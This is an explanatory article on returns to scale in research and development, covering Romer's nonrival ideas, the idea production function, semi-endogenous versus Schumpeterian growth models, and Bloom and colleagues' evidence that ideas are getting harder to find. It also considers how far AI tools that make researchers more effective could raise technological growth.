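# Returns to scale in research and development, and whether AI can make research much more efficient

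## What do economists mean by returns to research?

Returns to research are the technical progress that an economy, an industry or a laboratory gets for its research and development (R&D) effort. Economists usually find that these returns diminish. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, and each advance tends to make the next one harder. The subject is part of growth theory, the study of why living standards rise over the long run. It has drawn attention outside economics because AI systems now help researchers and do part of their work. If AI multiplied the world's research effort, the gain in technology would depend on how steeply returns diminish.

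### Why ideas differ from goods

Most goods, such as a barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time, are rival, meaning that one person's use keeps everyone else from using them. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won the economist a Nobel prize, discusses one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Parents dissolve a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in the right proportion of water, and the drink saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration. The recipe is nonrival because any number of parents can use it at once, although each child needs a separate dose.

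Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it can reuse the same design. Now suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours on design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Two factories and 200 workers would then make 200,000 of the better drives a year. Doubling every input, including design hours, would triple the total storage produced.

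Let X stand for all the rival inputs (buildings, machines, workers), A for the level of technology, and F(A, X) for output. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling both the rival inputs and technology must therefore more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. A new computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

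Skills, unlike ideas, are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person who can be in only one place at a time. Training a second person also costs as much as training the first. Researchers are therefore scarce, even though any number of people can use their findings at once. The use of a nonrival idea can still be restricted, but only in part. A patent can stop other firms from selling an inventor's widget, but it cannot stop other inventors from reading the patent application and learning something that helps them design a different product. Later researchers therefore always gain some of the value of a discovery.

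The increasing returns described so far come from using ideas, whereas returns to research concern producing them and may well diminish.

### Total factor productivity

To study the production of ideas, economists need a measure of technology. The usual one for a whole economy goes back to Robert Solow, who in the 1950s wrote output as

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, and a is capital's share of output. The multiplier A is total factor productivity (TFP): output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists compute its growth as a remainder. Suppose that output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, capital per worker grows by 1.5 percent, and capital's share is one third. Capital then accounts for half a percentage point of growth, and the other 1.5 points are growth in TFP.

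Solow ran this calculation on American data for 1909 to 1949. Output per worker more than doubled over that period, while capital per worker rose by only about 30 percent, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay written for the website Roots of Progress. Solow attributed 87.5 percent of the gain to technical factors, which surprised economists, who had seen capital accumulation as the source of growth.

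TFP is a rough measure of technology because, as a remainder, it includes whatever the other terms miss. It also rises when firms organise work better, when capital moves to firms that use it well and, in some versions, when workers get more schooling. Economists who study a single industry can often use a more direct measure for A, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn yield per acre.

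### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation that gives the speed of technical progress for a given research input and a given level of technology:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × (e·S)^λ

- The growth rate of A is the percentage by which technology improves in a year.
- S is the number of researchers.
- e is their effectiveness, the amount of research input that one researcher supplies. Better tools, including AI tools, raise it.
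- The product e·S is the research input. AI systems that do researchers' work count towards it as well.
- λ (lambda) is the return to simultaneous effort: the percentage by which progress speeds up today when research input rises by one percent. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find: the percentage by which the growth from a fixed research input falls when technology improves by one percent.
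- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

What "harder" means depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat one idea as one proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If β is between 0 and 1, a fixed team adds more to A each year in absolute terms, but less as a percentage. If β equals 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year. If β exceeds 1, the absolute gains shrink too. β reflects the net effect of accumulated knowledge, which helps later researchers, and the loss of easy discoveries, which hurts them.

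Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research input. The table below shows how it changes in a hypothetical field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic. The field starts with 1,000 researchers and technology growing 2 percent a year.

| Situation | S | e | A | Research input (e·S) | Growth per year | Research productivity (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
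| Start | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| Four times the researchers, same moment | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 4% | 1/2 |
| Same researchers, technology twice as advanced | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1% | 1/2 |
| Eight times the researchers with better tools, technology four times as advanced | 8,000 | 2 | 4 | 16,000 | 2% | 1/16 |

### Crowding now and difficulty later

People often treat λ and β as the same thing and call both "diminishing returns". The table shows why they are easy to confuse. Research productivity halves if the staff quadruples overnight, but it also halves if technology doubles while the staff stays the same, so you can't tell from research productivity alone which happened.

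Unlike the effect of β, crowding depends on how many people work at once, so spreading the same work over time relieves it. In the invented field, 4,000 researchers improve technology by 4 percent in one year, while 1,000 researchers improve it by 8 percent in four years, with the same number of researcher-years. If the field cut its staff from 4,000 back to 1,000, research productivity would immediately return to its old level. The effect of β would remain however the field arranged its staff, because the next improvements are harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

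Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort. Suppose technology in the invented field has doubled, and growth is to continue at 2 percent a year. The doubling has cut A^(−β) in half, so (e·S)^λ has to double. With λ at 0.5, that takes four times the research input. Technology has doubled once and input has to double twice, so r is one half. In general, each lasting doubling of research input eventually yields r doublings of technology.

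The full gain takes decades to arrive. If research input doubles and stays doubled, growth in the hypothetical field jumps from 2 percent to about 2.8 percent, then falls as technology advances. Technology eventually ends up about 41 percent (half a doubling) above the level it would otherwise have reached, but after fifty years it is only about 21 percent above. Fields with the same r can also respond at different speeds. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 also has an r of one half, and so the same long-run gain, but doubling its research input immediately doubles its growth.

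### Better researchers, lower research productivity

Researchers' effectiveness and research productivity are different measures, and in the last row of the table they move in opposite directions. Better tools have made each researcher twice as effective, and there are eight times as many researchers, so research input is sixteen times what it was. Growth is still 2 percent, because technology is four times as advanced and each further percent is harder to get. Research productivity has therefore fallen to one sixteenth of its earlier level. Growth per researcher, which leaves the better tools out of the count, has fallen to one eighth.

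Research productivity can therefore fall even when researchers are as hardworking and able as before. It can also fall while better tools are speeding up growth. Without those tools, the field in the last row would be growing at about 1.4 percent.

The distinction between the two depends on how research input is measured. Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of such people that the money could hire. This method gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less, and it includes spending on equipment. A cheap tool that made all researchers faster, such as an inexpensive AI tool, would barely increase this measure of input. The extra progress would therefore appear in their data as higher research productivity, although in the notation used here it belongs to e.

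### How the equation arose

Solow's theory took the rate of technological improvement as given. Romer's 1990 paper explained improvement as the result of decisions by people seeking profit. Firms pay for research because patents let them sell new designs above the cost of production. Romer's equation for research sets λ to 1 and β to 0, which makes growth proportional to research input. He measured that input in human capital (years of education and training) rather than the number of researchers.

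If β is zero, a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth for ever. Doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate, and r has no finite value. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He said he had chosen this form partly for convenience and partly because recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were running out. He called it an empirical question whether they were running out.

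Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that growth had not kept pace with the number of researchers. In a passage that *Draft for comment* quotes, he cites official counts showing that the number of scientists and engineers in American R&D rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. According to Romer's equation, the growth rate should have risen about fivefold, but nothing like that had happened.

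Jones kept most of Romer's model but allowed β to be greater than zero. (In his older papers he wrote the equation for the absolute change in A, with an exponent φ equal to 1 − β, so Romer's case is φ = 1.) A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth needs a research input that keeps rising. Because the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely, long-run growth in this model depends on population growth. William Nordhaus, Edmund Phelps and others had reached that conclusion in the 1960s, and it is still disputed.

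The change also made nonrivalry more important to the explanation of growth. As Jones explained in his 2019 review, if a fixed group of researchers could generate exponential growth by itself, living standards would keep rising even if ideas were as rival as machines. That no longer holds when β is above zero. A growing population of researchers then produces a growing stock of ideas, and incomes rise only because everyone can use the whole stock.

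*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) offered an explanation for the same facts that doesn't require ideas to be getting harder to find. A larger market supports more products, and if every product needs its own research to keep improving, total research can rise without any single product improving faster. Research productivity could then be constant within each product even as it falls in the national totals. This is a fair objection to evidence from whole economies, but Bloom and colleagues tested it on particular products and firms and found research productivity falling almost everywhere. Their estimates of β differ widely: 0.2 for computer chips, 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, 7.2 for corn on one of two measures, and below zero for cotton on one of two measures.

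This wide spread is a reason to be cautious about treating β as a law of nature. Even within one field, the equation assumes that β stays the same as technology advances, and Jones sees no obvious reason why it should. He compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the total supply is finite. Ideas could be easy to find for a while and then hard, or the reverse, or they could get steadily easier to find until they ran out.

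## How much growth do more effective researchers bring?

If β does stay constant despite that doubt, the effect of better tools for researchers depends mainly on whether the tools improve once or keep improving.

### Why steady growth needs rising research input

Take a field in which research input (e·S) grows by n percent a year. The extra input by itself would raise the growth rate of technology by λ × n percent a year. With λ = 1 and n = 3 percent, for instance, a growth rate of 1 percent would become 1.03 percent after a year if technology stood still. But technology does not stand still. If it advances at a rate g, the rising difficulty of new ideas lowers the growth rate by β × g percent a year. Growth holds steady only when the two effects cancel, which happens when β × g equals λ × n. Therefore

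long-run growth rate of A = λ × n / β

The field's growth rate moves towards this rate wherever it starts. When growth is faster, the rising difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth in research input, so growth slows. When growth is slower, research input more than makes up for the rising difficulty, so growth speeds up. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on n, and so ultimately on population growth.

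The formula depends only on the growth rate of e·S, not on the level of e or S. Having ten times as many researchers, or making researchers ten times as effective, therefore raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Along the steady path A is proportional to (e·S)^(λ/β), so multiplying research input by ten eventually multiplies technology by 10^(λ/β), or 10^r. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would raise the growth rate permanently.

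Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, applies this to the talent that China, India and other developing countries could add to world research. He thinks the number of researchers could rise by a factor of three or even seven. If r is one third, that would eventually raise technology to 1.44 or 1.91 times the level it would otherwise reach. If half the gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

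The formula also implies that technology approaches a ceiling if research input shrinks every year. According to Jones's equations, with λ = 1, β = 3 and growth of 1 percent, if the research workforce began to shrink by 1 percent a year, technology would never exceed about 1.6 times its present level.

### A tenfold improvement overnight

Now suppose growth is steady at 1 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. The number of researchers must be growing by 3 percent a year, since 1 × 3 / 3 = 1. Suppose also that a new tool makes every researcher ten times as effective overnight and never improves after that.

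Technology is still where it was the day before, so growth jumps to 10 percent. By the end of the first year technology is about 9 percent better. Because β is 3, this cuts the growth from a given research input by nearly a quarter. The number of researchers has meanwhile risen by only 3 percent, and growth is already down to 7.9 percent. It is about 3 percent after ten years and 2 percent after twenty. The exact expressions, with t for the number of years since the jump, are

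growth rate = 10% / (10 − 9·exp(−0.03t))

technology relative to its old path = (10 − 9·exp(−0.03t))^(1/3)

As t grows, the first approaches 1 percent and the second approaches 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

The table repeats the calculation with β = 0.2, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips. (The value of 3 is close to their estimate for the whole American economy.) Long-run growth is again 1 percent, which now takes only 0.2 percent more researchers each year.

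| Years after the jump | Growth per year (β = 3) | Technology relative to old path (β = 3) | Growth per year (β = 0.2) | Technology relative to old path (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.5 | 8.5% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7 | 7.4% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.0 | 5.4% | 22 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.1 | 3.8% | 126 |
| Eventually | 1% | 2.15 | 1% | 100,000 |

The last figure is a calculation rather than a forecast, because technology would take nearly a thousand years to get even halfway there, and nobody has grounds for assuming that β stays constant for that long. The earlier rows are more useful. After twenty years, a tool with the same initial effect in both fields yields 1.7 times the technology in one and 4.5 times in the other.

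Jones gives a formula for how long growth takes to fall halfway back to its long-run rate. In the example it takes about 3 years if β is 3 and 48 years if β is 0.2. Growth that starts faster also slows sooner, because it exhausts the easier ideas sooner. For a field that starts at 2 percent instead of 10, Jones calculates that the same fall takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2.

A level effect can still be large. Even with β at 3, the field gets as far in the first twenty years as it would otherwise have got in about 74. Level effects can also follow one another for generations. Jones splits the 2 percent annual growth of American income per person since the 1950s into its sources, in what he describes as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. More schooling contributed 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people working 0.2, better allocation of people and capital 0.3, and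 a rising share of the population in research 0.7. These are all level effects, because none of these changes can continue for ever. Population growth, the only lasting source in his model, contributed 0.3 points. If the temporary sources ran out and nothing replaced them, growth would fall to about 0.3 percent a year.

### Tools that keep improving

Research input grows at the sum of two rates, the growth of the number of researchers and the growth of their effectiveness. If effectiveness keeps rising, it therefore enters the long-run formula in the same way as a growing workforce:

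growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S + growth rate of e) / β

With λ still 1, β still 3 and the number of researchers still growing by 3 percent a year, holding growth at 2 percent requires research input to grow by 6 percent a year, so effectiveness must grow by 3 percent. Holding growth at 10 percent requires research input to grow by 30 percent a year and effectiveness by 27 percent. The single tenfold tool raised growth to 10 percent only for a moment. Keeping it there would take another tenfold gain in effectiveness every eight and a half years, and after twenty years researchers would have to be about 220 times as effective as at the start.

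If β is 0.2, effectiveness has to rise by only 1.8 percent a year to hold growth at 10 percent.

An AI system that speeds up research but then stops improving raises growth only temporarily, while a succession of systems, each better than the last by a similar percentage, raises growth for as long as the succession continues. The lasting effect on growth therefore depends on how much more effective AI makes researchers each year, which can't be determined from a single measurement of how much it helps them today.

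Economists have long asked whether better human researchers could take the place of more researchers. Jones thinks it unlikely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years raise every researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, and the next generation starts from zero again. Robert Lucas's 1988 model allows skill to grow without limit, but only by assuming that what people learn in an hour is proportional to what they already know. Jones doubts that a child whose parents have twice as much human capital learns twice as much per hour of school. He adds that, on Lucas's assumption, the long rise in American schooling should have accelerated growth, but it did not.

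AI systems are free of one of those limits, since a new system can start with the abilities of the old one. It is less clear whether their usefulness in research can grow at a steady percentage for decades. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, criticise earlier work for adding AI to the idea production function as a tool that raises efficiency, with no equation for how AI itself develops. This is a good criticism, because without such an equation the modeller chooses a growth rate for e, and that choice largely decides the result. Their own simulations include such equations and produce explosive growth only under combinations of parameter values that they consider unlikely. In one of their three models, long-run growth can explode, collapse or stay constant, depending on how hard new ideas are to find.

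### What the simple model leaves out

In the worked example, growth reaches 10 percent on the first day, but actual discoveries take years to test, manufacture and adopt. A fixed delay would postpone the burst of growth without changing the level that technology finally reaches, though it could make the first decade look disappointing.

The model also has a single technology with a single β. Jones suggests that new ideas may be relatively easy to find in semiconductors and agriculture and much harder to find in education and construction. If so, a tool that made all researchers ten times as effective would advance some industries a lot and others hardly at all, and the effect on living standards would depend on how much people needed what the slower industries produce.

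Research also uses machines. If equipment makes up a share m of research input and its stock grows in line with the economy, technical progress increases the stock of equipment, which offsets part of the rising difficulty of research. With λ = 1, Jones's version of the model gives long-run growth of n / (β − m) instead of n / β. If m is one third, β is 3 and n is 3 percent, growth is 1.125 percent instead of 1 percent. The correction is small in this example, but it would be large if β were small. If m reached β, growth would accelerate instead of settling at a constant rate.

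Finally, the model describes the world as a whole, or at least the group of countries at the technological frontier. Jones warns against applying it to a single country, because ideas cross borders. Singapore's growth, for example, comes partly from ideas developed elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if only one country's researchers became more effective, other countries would share the gains, and that country's income would rise by less than the worked example suggests.

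### The case for a permanent effect on growth

Some economists reject the conclusion that more research effort brings only a level effect. Their models, which go by the name "fully endogenous" or "Schumpeterian", build on Young's idea of research spread over a growing number of products. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, set out this theory alongside the semi-endogenous one. In the notation used so far, with Q for the number of products, it reads

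growth rate of A = θ × (e·S / Q)^λ

The term A^(−β) drops out because β is zero for each product. Since Q rises in proportion to population, growth depends on the share of its resources a society devotes to research. With λ = 1, a country that permanently raised its research spending from 2 to 4 percent of output would permanently double its growth rate. In the semi-endogenous model, the same increase raises growth only temporarily, but productivity stays higher than it would otherwise have been.

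Here, the tenfold tool would permanently raise growth from 1 to 10 percent. After fifty years, technology would be 90 times as advanced as on the old path, compared with twice as advanced in the semi-endogenous example with β at 3. However, Ha and Howitt allow the number of products to depend on the skill of the workforce as well as its size. If AI made everybody more capable and the number of products rose in proportion, research per product would not change, and neither would growth.

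The main theoretical objection is that the result holds only for exact values. If β is even slightly above zero, the growth effect eventually fades, leaving only a level effect. The number of products must also keep pace exactly with population, or population growth would speed growth up or slow it down. Jones has called these two conditions a double knife-edge. His own theory also requires one exact proportionality, because it assumes that population can grow exponentially. He replies that this assumption has a physical basis, since cells, bacteria and people reproduce in proportion to their numbers, and he sees no comparable reason why ideas should.

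### What the tests have found

According to semi-endogenous theory, steady productivity growth requires research input to keep growing. According to Schumpeterian theory, it requires only that research keep a steady share of the economy. Ha and Howitt compared these predictions with American data for the second half of the twentieth century. The number of scientists and engineers in R&D kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds, while productivity growth showed no overall trend. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of output every year from 1957 to 2000. Both facts fit Schumpeterian theory better.

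They also tested for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series that each drift over time. They did not find the relationship between research input and productivity that semi-endogenous theory implies, but they did find the one between R&D and output that the rival theory implies. When they fitted both theories to the earlier years and forecast the later ones, the semi-endogenous forecasts were wrong by almost twice as much on average as the rival theory's, because they predicted a slowdown that had not come by 2000. Over the full period, however, neither theory tracked productivity much better than a straight line.

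The result depends partly on what counts as research. Space and defence made up more than half of American R&D in some years. When Ha and Howitt left them out, the growth of the research workforce no longer showed a significant decline, and research spending rose steadily as a share of output, which fits Schumpeterian theory less well. The forecasts and most of the cointegration tests still favoured that theory.

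The predicted slowdown may only have been late. Jones notes that productivity has grown more slowly since about 2003, and that growth in American research employment fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. The productivity slowdown could have other causes, but it considerably weakens the objection that the forecasts failed. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) used data from 1953 to 2018 and found evidence against the fully endogenous model and in favour of others, including the semi-endogenous one. Kruse-Andersen expects the slowdown to continue for decades. An earlier version of the paper, with data to 2014, put the eventual growth of output per worker somewhere between zero and 1.1 percent a year.

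More published studies support the Schumpeterian theory than the semi-endogenous one. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* lists seven studies of whole economies that support the Schumpeterian side. In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Herzer (2020) reviewed 17 studies that tested the theories against each other. He found much support for the Schumpeterian side but argues that every one of the 17 has at least one serious flaw. Many, for example, measure ideas by counting patents. American patents multiplied so fast between 1980 and 2014 that, if they were a good measure of ideas, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent.

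Herzer also argues that much of the evidence cited for Schumpeterian theory is consistent with semi-endogenous theory too. Studies often find that productivity grows faster where research takes a larger share of the economy, but semi-endogenous theory also implies faster growth after that share rises, for as long as the adjustment lasts. Herzer tested the theories on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014 and found strong evidence for the semi-endogenous model, though that period is short for a question about long-run growth.

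The same difficulty affects tests that use government policy. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth* examined American manufacturing and found that tax credits for research had long-lasting effects on growth, while subsidies had only short-lived effects. The study concludes that, on balance, these results support fully endogenous theory, but it describes the effect of policy as "persistent, if not permanent". If β is 0.2, a temporary effect could easily last longer than the period the data cover.

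The best evidence against a permanent growth effect is still the work of Bloom and colleagues on individual products, for which Schumpeterian theory requires β to be zero. But Almeida and colleagues report two estimates that differ from theirs. Ang and Madsen (2015) studied 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and found a β of only about 0.02, and Klüppel and Knott (2023) put it slightly below zero. Herzer doubts the first estimate because Ang and Madsen's tests imply that the stock of patents, their measure of knowledge, had no lasting upward trend over 140 years in which incomes rose enormously, so it could hardly have caused the rise.

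If β were 0.02, a tenfold rise in effectiveness would still be producing growth of more than 9 percent after fifty years, nearly the same as if β were zero. With β at 3, growth would be back close to 1 percent by then. For a forecast covering a few decades, the size of β therefore matters much more than whether it is exactly zero.

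## Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom and colleagues, who published the final version of their paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Research productivity fell in almost every case they studied, and growth stayed steady only because research input kept rising.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research

Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by graduates' earnings instead of just correcting it for inflation, because higher real wages raise spending without adding researchers. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people for fifty years while real wages double. Its inflation-adjusted spending also doubles. If growth stayed constant and we compared it with that spending, we would wrongly conclude that research productivity had halved.

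They also assume that λ is 1. If it is lower, part of what they count as rising difficulty is crowding. They argue that duplication should matter less when a field grows gradually over decades than when it doubles within a year.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or about 35 percent growth a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the semiconductor research of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and found that it rose by a factor of 18. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year.

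The factor by which research productivity fell depends on which spending is counted. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so much of Intel's later research probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the factor fell to 8. A broader count gave 26. Counting Intel's spending alone would have given 347. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so leaving out companies such as Fairchild would greatly exaggerate the fall.

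"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in crops by the average harvest per acre on American farms, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, the amount of research on better corn seed rose by a factor of 23, while its productivity fell by a factor of 52. If research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is also counted, the productivity of corn research fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is the exception on this wider count, as its research rose only 1.7-fold and became more productive. An OECD essay reports that broader measures of technological progress in American agriculture have also slowed, and that climate and pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

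Pharmaceutical research rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the overall fall was by a factor of 5. Because a count of drugs gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease. They measured research input by the number of scientific publications or, more narrowly, of published clinical trials. Breast cancer research saved about 16 years of life per 100,000 people for each published trial in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006. However, cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas may get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

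To check whether these fields were unusual, they also studied publicly traded American firms. At the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, sales growth per unit of research fell on average by a factor of 9. It rose at 12 percent of the firms and stayed roughly constant at only 4 percent. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, which could bias the result. But when they included those decades and counted sales growth in them as 1 percent, sales growth per unit of research still fell by a factor of about 8.

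"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth in the whole American economy with spending on R&D and other nonrival goods, such as software and books. Research input rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

Where the table gives two figures for a crop, the first counts only research on seeds and the second adds research on crop protection. For diseases, the first figure uses all publications and the second only clinical trials. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they measured its output in absolute amounts instead of percentages.

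| Field | Years | Growth of research input per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 7.8% / 4.2% | 9.9% / 6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.9% / 5.0% | 7.3% / 4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 4.5% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
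| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 5.9% / 1.3% | 3.4% / −1.3% (a rise) | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 6.0% | 3.5% | – |
| Cancer, all types | 1975–2006 | 4.0% / 8.5% | 0.6% / 5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.7% / 9.0% | 6.8% / 10.1% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.6% / 7.1% | 3.7% / 7.2% | – |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | 6.7% | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| Firms, by stock-market value | three decades | 5.6% | 9.2% | 0.9 |
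| Firms, by employment | three decades | 6.9% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | three decades | 2.4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |

### Why β differs so much between fields

Chips have one of the faster falls in research productivity but by far the smallest positive β. With λ at 1, β is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is 5.1% divided by roughly 1.5%, or 3.4. Research productivity falls at similar rates in both, but chips improve more than twenty times as fast, so each 1% improvement in chips makes the next only slightly harder to achieve.

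Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the expansion worthwhile, since so many other industries use chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry's research input doubled about four times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. In the whole economy, research input doubled between four and five times from the 1930s to the 2000s, but TFP doubled only about one and a half times, so r was about a third.

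The unit of measurement also affects β. To fit four times as many transistors on a chip, engineers have to halve each transistor's width. Using width instead of transistor count to measure progress halves the rate of improvement but leaves the fall in research productivity unchanged, which gives a β of 0.4. Comparing β for transistors with β for bushels of corn is therefore risky. The values near 1 for firms also need care. Sales in the three-decade sample grew by roughly 10 percent a year, but Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that sales can grow for reasons other than new ideas.

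### Two explanations

The simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Crop breeders, for example, try the most promising crosses first, and they can discover each good variety only once.

The second explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, which economists call the burden of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) argued for this in 2009, and showed that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 has 35 productive years instead of 40, an eighth fewer. Researchers can also learn a narrower field, but then a project needs more specialists.

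The burden of knowledge would lower research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' figures mainly through larger teams, because those figures count people paid from research budgets and mostly leave out students. Longer education instead reduces the supply of researchers. Reorganising research can't bring back easy ideas that have already been found, but better teaching, or AI tools that spare researchers some of the learning, could lighten the burden of knowledge.

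Research productivity can also fall even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. In their figures, this would look the same as ideas getting harder to find.

### Why should constant percentage growth be the benchmark?

In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, DeLong (2017) accepted that progress is getting harder as Bloom and colleagues define it, but asked why their definition should be the benchmark. He also found it unsurprising that innovations add less to people's wellbeing as people get richer.

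In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how much the definition of an idea can matter. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors the industry added per year grew more than a million-fold over that period, while research input grew 18-fold. The transistor counts are consistent with both definitions, so they can't settle which one is right.

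Bloom and colleagues defend their percentage-based definition as the one growth theory needs, because living standards have grown by a fairly steady percentage for a long time and economists want to know whether a steady research effort could sustain that. The choice of definition also matters much less outside the chip industry. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the absolute gain per unit of research fell by a factor of about 14, compared with 41 for the percentage gain. Corn yields roughly doubled, so the absolute gain fell by a factor of about 6, compared with 12 for the percentage gain. A fixed team's absolute gains also shrink when β is above 1, as it is for the economy and for nearly all the crop measures. Switching to absolute gains, as DeLong's question suggests, therefore reverses the conclusion for chips but not for the whole economy.

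### Do the case studies support the general claim?

Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of research productivity from one field to the next. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in absolute gains instead of percentages, because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that anyone who picks a unit that makes past progress look steady will find that research productivity fell wherever research expanded, however fast progress was. They add that American TFP since 1950 and crop yields have also followed roughly straight lines, but that Bloom and colleagues still used percentages for both.

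The medical evidence is weak because whether research productivity rose or fell depends on how ideas are measured. Guzey and colleagues calculate that it rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 if each further year of life expectancy takes more ideas than the last, which is plausible because the risk of death rises steeply with age. If ideas are measured by percentage gains instead, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The evidence from crops and the whole economy is more reliable, since research productivity there falls with either percentage or absolute gains.

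Another criticism is that case studies of existing technologies miss new ones. A study of vacuum tubes would have revealed nothing about transistors, and ideas could get harder to find within every technology while new technologies made up for it. Nicholas Bloom agreed in an interview that individual areas slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. Since the case studies were mainly a test of theories like Young's, any claim about ideas in general has to rest on the national figures, and therefore on TFP.

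Guzey and colleagues reject TFP as a measure of innovation altogether. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. When Wikipedia replaced encyclopaedias that people paid for, measured output fell although readers were better off.

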